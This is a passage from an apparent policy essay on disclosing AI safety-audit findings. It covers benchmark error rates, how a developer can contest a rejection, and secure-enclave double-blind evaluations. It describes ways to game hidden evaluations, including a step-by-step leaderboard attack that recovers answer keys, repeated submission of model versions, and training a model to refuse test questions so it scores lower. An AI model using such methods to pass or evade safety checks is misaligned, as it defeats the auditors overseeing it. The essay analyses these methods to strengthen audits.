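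It is harder to decide whether to publish the test conditions. To judge whether 83% is a fair result, a reader needs to know what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how the testers phrased their requests. An attacker could use the same details to get good answers from the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that all three were weak on examples of test material and on detailed test conditions. The developers may have left these out to be safe or to avoid scrutiny. Readers could tell which if each report gave a reason for the omission.

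### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people, and the teams wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

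The US government, which had helped pay for the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

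The board had named a specific harm, that someone might follow the methods to make a dangerous virus, so its request would probably have met the burden that advocates of openness propose. The sharing plan failed because someone had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified, hold the details, and stop recipients from passing them on. Many of the people with the best claim to the details worked where H5N1 was circulating and needed to know which mutations to watch for. Export controls made sharing harder because they largely exempt published research but can apply to research kept restricted. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to the journal.

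At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu researchers and officials concluded that redacting these two papers wasn't viable, because health agencies needed the findings soon and nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted details under so many national and international laws. They preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board now thought the papers contained no information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might help countries spot a dangerous strain. Fouchier had also made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May,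 about eight and a half months after receiving it, and *Science* published Fouchier's in late June, after nearly ten months.

The reversal does not prove that the first request was wrong. The board was judging different texts with new information, a third of its members still opposed printing Fouchier's paper, and one member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. But the case is good evidence that a promise to share redacted details is worth little unless someone has already worked out how to keep it. An AI auditor who wants to warn other developers would find sharing details easier, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and many auditors already work with several of them. An auditor who promised the details to any qualified researcher would face the same questions as the US government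 did in 2012, probably with less legal help.

### What a harmless summary can reveal

Even with their methods redacted, the flu papers would still have shown that H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier had already said so at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board asked for cuts. Knowing that something is possible can save an attacker from wasting years on approaches that don't work.

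A summary of an AI audit can give the same kind of help. The finding about the virology test contains no dangerous biology, but a reader can learn from it which model to ask and what to ask about. If auditors publish comparable scores for ten models, an attacker can pick the highest-scoring one. The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to analyse what someone could infer from the information they share, as well as its explicit content. This advice is sensible, but an auditor can't follow it very reliably without knowing what an attacker already has.

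Requiring auditors to show a specific harm can also defeat the purpose of withholding. To show why a sentence is dangerous, the auditor may have to explain which laboratory step it would help with, and that explanation may be more useful to an attacker than the sentence. The auditor could give the full reason to a trusted reviewer and only a general one to the public, but then outsiders would again have to take someone's word that the withholding was justified.

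Barr's warning that the Fed couldn't take back a disclosure also applies to audit findings, but how much it matters depends on who holds the AI model's weights. If only the developer has them, it can repair the flaw or withdraw the model. Once the weights are released, anyone with a copy can keep using the old version, and a published jailbreak will still work on it. Withholding a finding can also do lasting damage, because another developer who wasn't warned may release weights with the same flaw.

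These objections are strongest against publishing prompts, answers and detailed scores, and very weak against publishing how long the auditor had, which protections were switched on, who paid for the audit, or why someone removed a passage. An attacker gains almost nothing from those facts, and outsiders need them to tell a careful audit from a rushed one.

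## How much a developer must see to contest a rejection

A developer that wants to overturn a rejection may need to see more than the public does, but how much more depends on the mistake in the audit. One line of a log would be enough to show that the auditor tested an old version of the model, but someone has to read the question to show that its answer key is wrong. Recent checks of well-known AI test sets found many bad questions.

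### Six grounds of challenge

A rejection can be wrong for at least six reasons. For each one, the table lists the least revealing layer of the finding that would expose the error.

| What may be wrong | Example | Least revealing layer that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The auditor's account ran without the output filter | Method, as a record of the test run |
| Standard | The auditor used a threshold meant for a different kind of model | Standard applied |
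| Sample size | The score is 3 points over the line and the margin of error is 10 | Overall score, with the number of questions |
| Grading | The grader counts a refusal as a helpful answer | Method if the scoring rule is wrong, full transcripts if the grader misapplied a sound rule |
| Questions | The answer key contains a mistake | Item-level results, with the question text and the key |
| Link to real harm | The auditor treats a quiz on textbook facts as proof that the model could help build a weapon | Method, including the types of question and how human experts scored |

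A developer can argue all of these, except faults in the grading or the questions, without seeing any test questions. A gist of the kind that British courts require could include everything the developer needs for those arguments.

Mistakes in a test's settings can greatly distort a model's score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, 2026) ran ten models through eight cybersecurity test sets and found that one setting could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case, the testing software cut a model off at its first line break, while it was still reasoning, so it never gave an answer. Letting it finish and marking only the final answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

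Berriche and colleagues list nine settings that affect a score, including the prompt template, the limit on answer length, and the rule for deciding which answers count towards the total. A record of all nine need not contain any test questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a web page about a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives the full prompt, the software tools available to the model and the limit on how much text it may process, although Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private. An AI auditor could give a developer the same kind of record, leaving out the prompt if it is a jailbreak.

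The line-break fault made a model look weaker than it was. A developer accused of building a dangerous model would instead look for settings that made the model more helpful to the auditor than it would be to the public. The test dates matter too. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. A developer that had since added a safeguard could then ask for a new test without disputing the old one.

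A description of the method may also be enough to show that a high score doesn't imply real harm. Berriche and colleagues report that in four of the eight cyber test sets, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge rather than analysis. A model could do very well on those and still be little use to someone trying to break into a network.

Some grading faults are visible in the scoring rule. For example, if a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, 10 wrongly and 60 in a form the grading software can't read, an auditor that drops the unreadable answers will report 75% instead of 30%. But if the rule is sound and the grader misapplied it, someone has to compare the model's answers with the key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that grading faults therefore take more work to detect than faults visible in the question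 or the key. Grading faults can easily arise in biology, where testers sometimes use a language model to mark long answers, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor tests models on 100 hidden questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and rejects any model that answers at least 55% correctly. One model answers 58 correctly. This example is invented, but the size of the test is realistic. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a set of 101 text-only questions on virology and another of 82 on faulty laboratory protocols.

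If the auditor discloses only the verdict, the developer can do little except ask for reasons or point to its own test results. It can't tell whether the model exceeded the threshold by one question or by forty. It is in much the same position as the chemical companies that knew their risk tier but not how DHS had calculated it.

The developer can work out the margin of error once it knows the score and the number of questions. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 48% to 68%. The rejection line is well inside that interval. A model that would answer exactly 55% of all such questions correctly would get 58 or more out of 100 about three times in ten.

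The developer could therefore argue that the auditor hasn't shown that the model is over the threshold. To reduce the margin of error to three percentage points either way, the auditor would need about 1,040 questions, roughly ten times as many as it has. The auditor could reply that the model is still more likely to be over the threshold than under it, and that this is enough when the possible harm is an epidemic. The two sides can reasonably disagree about the standard of proof, and they can argue about it without showing the developer the test questions.

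The margin of error covers only luck in the choice of questions and assumes that every question is sound. Suppose the developer now receives the result on each question, with the question text and the answer key, and shows that 12 questions are invalid. In some, the answer key contains a common mistake that the model also makes. Others give away the answer in their wording. The auditor had marked the model correct on 10 of the 12. Without those 12, the score is 48 out of 88, or 54.5%, and the model passes.

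With only the outcomes by question number, the developer could have checked the auditor's addition. Topic labels might also have shown that most of the correct answers came from one area, but the developer still couldn't have found the 12 faults.

To change the verdict, the faults also had to fall mostly on questions the model got right. If the model had got only 9 of the 12 invalid questions right, its score without them would have been 49 out of 88, or 55.7%, and the rejection would have stood. If faults fell on questions at random, the model would have got 10 or more of the 12 right only about one time in twenty. A developer who wants to overturn a rejection therefore has to show that the faults raised the model's score, not just that the test has faults.

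The new verdict is no more certain than the old one. The 95% interval for 48 out of 88 is about 44% to 65%, and one more correction could restore the rejection. If an expert reviewed the 40 answers still marked wrong and found one where the model was right and the answer key was mistaken, the score would return to 49 out of 88. The developer, like the banks commenting on the Fed's models, has no reason to look for errors that work in its favour.

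### How often test sets are wrong

Real test sets have had error rates above 12%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June that an audit had found "small but critical errors" in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review first flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

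Epoch could do this because it had built the test and held every problem and solution. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which commissioned the first 300 problems, would also have the solutions to all but 50 of them. Other developers could inspect only the few problems that Epoch had published. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how an outside reader found a mistake even in those. The first public example included a formula that made no sense, and the mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the error.

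After the correction, models' scores rose across the board, but their ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts one model's score on the hardest problems at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it, though it warns that the two figures were reported at different times. Errors that affect all models alike barely change a ranking. But a rejection depends on the score itself, and errors this large could put a model on the wrong side of almost any threshold.

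The rise in scores suggests that FrontierMath's errors mostly caused graders to mark correct answers as wrong. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same errors would make a model look safer than it is, so a developer that persuades an auditor to re-examine the test may strengthen the case for rejection.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real repairs to open-source software. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second check, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that were likely to be faulty,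 so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set, but about 16% of the 500 would be faulty even if the other 362 were perfect.

OpenAI also noticed that another of its models, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible as written, and took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. A developer could make the same argument about a biological test, but learning that the model had memorised the dangerous answers would do little to reassure an auditor.

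OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the whole set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, which led to a count of 249 (34.1%). The reviewers could see the instructions, tests, reference solutions and models' attempts.

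Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro would have inflated scores. The engineers found that weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, were the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

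Outsiders could check SWE-bench Pro too, because its tasks were public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes an account by someone who audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply. A developer that finds faults in an auditor's test would need both access to the questions and someone who is required to respond to its objections.

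The cyber test CyberGym offers a clearer example of an inflated score. A model must write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, and it succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked the materials for all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistencies in 338 (22.4%). They also examined one model's 1,286 successes. In 89 of these, the model seemed to have crashed the program through a different flaw, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Not counting these 99 as successes lowers the model's pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

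If an auditor had set a rejection line of 80%, that correction would have overturned the verdict. The developer would have needed to see the model's submissions to make the case, because 39 of the wrong hits came from tasks in which Ding and Wu found nothing wrong with the materials. They relied partly on a language model to identify the flaws, and say that these judgements need independent validation. The auditor could also fairly reply that a model able to exploit a real flaw by accident is no less worrying than one that exploits the intended flaw.

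Disagreement from several good models gives a developer only weak evidence that a key is wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions where a majority of models disagreed with the key. An automatic check of 998 of them confirmed 238 wrong answers in the key and found 653 false alarms.

Checks of biology questions have also found high error rates, though in tests of general knowledge, not of hazards. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions, against an estimated 6.49% across the whole test. When they left out the faulty questions, the virology score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 60% to 91%.

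*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be extremely hard, had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required a full accuracy check.

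Hidden tests of biological hazards could be more or less accurate than MMLU's virology questions. Many of the errors in MMLU's questions may have come from careless copying from a textbook, which specialists writing new questions would avoid. For one set of troubleshooting questions described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, experts with doctorates and laboratory experience submitted more than 100 protocols. The testers kept 52 after a quality check and used three questions on each.

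Faults in a secret test may last longer because fewer people see it. Sound questions can also go out of date. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which reviews 205 tasks from a test of biological data analysis, traces some disputes to later changes in software or outside databases. An auditor could publish how many faults its own reviewers find each year without revealing the questions.

### Checks that keep the questions hidden

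An auditor that won't show its questions to the developer can offer other checks, but each of them misses some kinds of error.

| Substitute | Errors it would catch | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another team re-runs the test | A wrong version or setting, or an unusual result from a single run | Bad questions and wrong keys, which the second team would inherit |
| A second grader marks the stored answers | Slips and bias in the marking | Wrong settings, and wrong keys if both graders rely on the same key |
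| The developer sees a sample of retired questions | Faulty writing or marking that runs through the whole test | Faults in particular questions still in use |
| The developer sees harmless questions on the same topic | Faults in the format, software and scoring rules | Wrong facts in the hazardous questions, and mistakes about whether the model refuses them |

In the invented example, a second team that used the same 100 questions and the same key would probably get a score near 58 again. If it also used the auditor's software, it would repeat any fault in the settings. A re-run is more useful when the second team writes its own software. When Berriche and colleagues did this, keeping the questions and answers unchanged, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one test.

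A re-run can also produce a different score without explaining the difference. In April 2025, Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath and got a score of about 10%, well below the one OpenAI had announced the previous December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI's earlier score came from a prerelease version and that the set of problems had also changed, so the two scores couldn't show that either side had made a mistake. A developer and an auditor can avoid this problem by agreeing on the model version and the set of problems before the second run.

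Two graders can agree and both be wrong. Ding and Wu had a language model assess every task twice with the same instructions, and the two assessments agreed on 92.9% of the tasks. They then had experts check a sample of the agreements, and corrected two labels as a result. A human second grader would be more useful if they worked out an answer before looking at the key. Even then, experts may honestly disagree. When Gema and colleagues had three people check the same questions for faults, their agreement was 0.67 on virology and 1 on formal logic, where 1 is perfect agreement.

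Retired questions would show the developer how the auditor writes and marks its tests, but a small sample can miss faults. If 12% of an auditor's questions are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 28% chance of containing no faulty ones, and a sample of twenty about an 8% chance. The auditor also has to choose the sample at random, or it may hand over its best questions. Retiring a question removes the danger of a model training on it, but the question may still contain dangerous knowledge, so this substitute suits secret tests better than hazardous ones.

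For hazardous material, the auditor could write parallel questions about a harmless virus and show the developer everything about them. The developer could then find a grading program that mishandles certain answers, or a question format that reveals the answer. But it could not conclude from the parallel questions that the hazardous ones were sound. MMLU's virology questions were about nine times as likely to be faulty as its questions overall, so even closely related sets may differ. If a model answers the harmless questions but refuses the hazardous ones, the parallel test provides little information about its safeguards.

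Auditors can also use statistics to look for bad questions before anyone reads them. If models with high overall scores tend to fail a question that models with low scores pass, the question or its answer key is probably faulty. Truong and colleagues tried several measures of this kind on nine test sets, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the questions flagged by a related method were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

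A developer usually can't do this alone, because it lacks other companies' results on the hidden questions. The auditor could do the calculation and tell the developer which question numbers looked suspicious and how its model did on them. An outside expert could then start with those questions.

Statistical checks work badly when the same mistake runs through the whole test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an automatic search for wrong labels in a large set of document pages. The search found only 10.5–22.8% of them, because it relied on a model that had learned the mistakes from those same labels. The 10 lucky answers in the invented example could also go undetected, because nearly every model gets a question right if it gives away its answer, so the question just looks easy.

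A wrong fact in a hazardous question can get past all these checks if the models, the graders and the answer key share the same mistake. To find it, someone who knows the subject has to check the question against other sources. A cleared representative could do this for both the passes and the failures, and report only the number of invalid questions and the score without them. This seems feasible for a test of 100 questions, since OpenAI assigned at least six engineers to each of 138 programming problems.

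The auditor can work out in advance when such a reading could change the verdict. In the invented example, 7 invalid questions would be enough to overturn the rejection if the model had got all of them right, because its score would fall to 51 out of 93, or 54.8%. If the model had answered 83 questions correctly, overturning the rejection would take 63 invalid questions, again all ones it had got right. That is a higher rate of faults than Gema and colleagues found even in MMLU's virology questions. An auditor could give the developer this number along with the score, and pay for an outside reading of the whole test whenever the number was small.

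## What each disclosure gives away, and technical ways to give away less

If the auditor shows its evidence to the developer, the developer may tune its model to the test, or the evidence may leak to someone who wants to misuse it. A developer can tune its model to a test without leaking the test, so evidence that companies game tests doesn't show that they leak documents.

### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

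Information theory measures a disclosure in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass-or-fail verdict therefore gives away at most one bit about a hidden test. A more precise result can give away more because it has more possible values. For a test of 100 questions with four options each, the maximums are as follows.

| What the auditor discloses | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
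|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score to the nearest 10 points | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Exact score | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Result on each question | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |
| Answer key | 4¹⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These figures measure how much of the answer key someone could reconstruct. They are a poor measure of how dangerous a disclosure is, because even a one-sentence jailbreak can cause a lot of harm.

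One exact score reveals very little about a 200-bit answer key, but each further score reveals more. If the questions are yes-or-no and someone can submit answers as often as they like, they can change one answer at a time, see whether the score goes up or down, and recover the whole key after about 100 submissions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works even when the organiser rounds the scores. They were writing about machine-learning competitions, in which a host such as Kaggle publishes the test questions, keeps the correct answers secret and ranks the entrants on a leaderboard. With yes-or-no questions, the attack has four steps:

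1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Note each list's score, which will be around 50% but a little higher or lower by luck.
3. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, take a majority vote among the remaining lists and submit the winning answers.

On a test of 100 questions, the lists that survive step 3 get about 54% right on average, barely better than guessing, but the majority vote combines many of these small advantages. The final submission should get about 60% right with 25 random lists, about 70% with 100, and about 86% with 400. The gain over 50% grows roughly as the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the gain until the score gets high.

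The attacker learns nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The attack produced an impressive leaderboard score, but the same submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers.

Rounding the scores may not stop the attack. In theory, it still works if the error in each reported score is at most 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 100 questions, that is 10 percentage points.

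An AI developer can't use this attack directly, because it submits a model and doesn't see the questions. But it can submit several versions of the model and keep the one that does best. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans. Anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that seems linked to acne.

In the invented example from the previous section, the auditor rejects any model that answers at least 55 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. A model that would answer 58% of all such questions correctly still has about a 24% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits five versions with the same true ability, and the results are independent, at least one will pass about three times in four. The real chance would be lower, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But the developer can keep trying even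 if it learns only whether each version passed, so an auditor has to limit the number of retests as well as the detail in each result.

Companies have done something similar on a public leaderboard, without needing leaked questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the company as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4.

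### Scores that give away less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Most of the random lists in the attack then reveal almost nothing because they don't score high enough, and each one that does raises the score the next must beat.

With the Ladder, the error in the announced best score provably grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow as the square root of k/n. If an attacker goes from 25 submissions to 625, the possible error on the ordinary leaderboard becomes five times as large, while the Ladder's limit rises by only about a quarter. No method can push the error below the square root of log(k)/n, which leaves a little room to improve on the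 Ladder.

A second version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. Suppose a developer retrains its model after a rejection and the outcome changes on 20 of the 100 questions, which makes the margin about 4.5 questions. If the model does better on 12 and worse on 8, the net gain is four, so the auditor repeats the old score. If it does better on 13 and worse on 7, the net gain is six, and the auditor announces the new score. But the margin shrinks when few results change. If the developer patched two questions and changed nothing else, the margin would be only about 1.4 questions, so the developer would see the new score and know that both patches had worked, which a fixed margin of five questions would hide.

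Blum and Hardt also ran the automatic version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest. The ranking hardly changed, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest entrants.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission. It holds only if the questions are a random sample of the kind the auditor cares about and each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company could in effect open a second account by having a customer submit the company's model.

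The guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 100 questions and ten submissions, the formula allows an error of about 28 percentage points, even without its constant factor. An auditor with a test that small can still sensibly use the Ladder, but can't claim that the mathematical guarantee protects the test.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues including Hardt, sets out another method, the reusable holdout. An auditor using it would write a practice set, which the developer may see, and a hidden set of the same kind. When the developer submits a model, the auditor compares its results on both. If they are close, the auditor reports only the practice result, which the developer could have worked out for itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, the auditor reports the hidden result with random noise added and deducts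 one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering.

The noise makes it hard to learn anything about a particular question. If the auditor swapped one hidden question for another, the probability of any given set of reports would change by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of hidden questions. With a budget of 5 and noise of about five percentage points, this factor is 1.02 for a test of 10,000 questions, which is excellent protection, but 7.4 for a test of 100 questions, which is very little protection.

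According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries the reusable holdout can safely answer grows with the square of the number of test questions, whereas with careless reuse it grows only in proportion. That helps most where test questions are easy to produce. Biology auditors have few, and a practice set on dangerous pathogens would itself be hazardous. The noise that the method adds to scores might also unfairly fail a developer near the threshold. An auditor could avoid this by using the exact score for the first verdict and adding noise only on retests.

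Writing new questions for each retest is simpler, because old scores reveal nothing about the new questions. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate safety test so that it can rotate them. This approach works if the auditor can afford experts to write the questions.

### How often models have already seen the test

A model can also learn a test's contents during training, which researchers call contamination. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models by Xu and colleagues, which they say found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of them. MINT Research notes that the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances" and gives no fraction. Trask and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that contamination inflates scores, and inflates them more when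 there is more contamination or the model is larger. A given leak would therefore most inflate the scores of the most capable models, which are the ones auditors most want to test.

Xu and colleagues studied public mathematical tests. Their results are good evidence that published questions end up in training data, but much weaker evidence that developers train on the private questions an auditor sends them. Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and promises not to log test prompts have long kept those prompts confidential, a claim their employer has an interest in making. Trask and colleagues, several of whom also work for Google, warn that such arrangements could fail to stop prompts from accidentally leaking into training.

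In a test of dangerous knowledge, accidental contamination would usually hurt the developer, because a model trained on the questions and answers would score higher and look more dangerous. A developer could deliberately game the test by training the model to refuse the questions, which lowers the score.

### Leaks to outsiders

AI companies have lost confidential material several times. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public.

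The first two cases support the worry about numbers of readers, since the material leaked through people the company had chosen to trust. The OpenAI case weakens one argument for showing developers everything, that a company unable to protect a report couldn't protect its model either. The discussions leaked, but according to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. An audit report is more likely to turn up in a discussion forum than on those systems.

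None of these cases involved an audit finding, and we can't estimate from them how likely one is to leak. A company that loses an auditor's report may never notice, and if it does, it has strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers or ask for a copy of the weights to run on its own. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argued in 2025 that existing methods were especially bad at protecting evaluators' secrets. One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

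OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software called PySyft, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset as stand-ins for their real secrets. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the partners spent the rest of the time writing the test and agreeing to it.

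The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. They covered hazards including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues set out the intended procedure, which runs roughly like this:

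1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to. The report also includes a number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
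3. Each party uploads its code and its secret material through an encrypted channel. It may hide parts of the code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they have agreed should get it, and shuts down.

The fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from the public source code and get the same fingerprint.

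AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor its own model's responses. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

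The trial fell short of the design in three ways. Google couldn't rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint. Finally, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

The last point matters most, because an enclave protects its user as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider, the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its questions, and the party that confirmed the enclave was genuine. The technical report supports the claim that Google could have seen the questions only by subverting its own service or hiding something in the code AVERI couldn't inspect. This is a weaker claim than that of Isaac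 and colleagues, who write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the protection is still far better than sending the questions in plain text. A second trial on another company's cloud, with a verifier independent of both parties, would remove much of the weakness.

Another limit of the 2024 trial is that its model fitted on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. According to the account of the trial, the timing of messages between those chips could reveal details of the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

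A serious drawback of this arrangement is that a developer that wants to contest a rejection can't look at its own model's answers. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that the enclave will also encrypt a copy of the transcripts for a cleared representative. The software already lets them choose who receives the result.

### A signed record of the audit

Attestation can also help settle disputes about what the auditor did. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave publishes a signed record linking fingerprints of the model, test code and questions to the final score. The record contains neither the questions nor the model's weights. If the developer later claims that the auditor tested an old version of the model, either side can compare fingerprints. If the developer suspects that the auditor changed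 the questions afterwards, a cleared representative can check the question file against the record.

The design also lets a developer compress its model inside an enclave before the audit to make it fit, and the enclave signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. After the audit, the public can use the model inside an enclave that starts only if the weights match those in the record. This check stops a developer from submitting a cautious model for testing and selling a different one, which a private test alone would not prevent.

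Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. They compared running it in the enclave with running it on the same processor power outside the enclave, and with running the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
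| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
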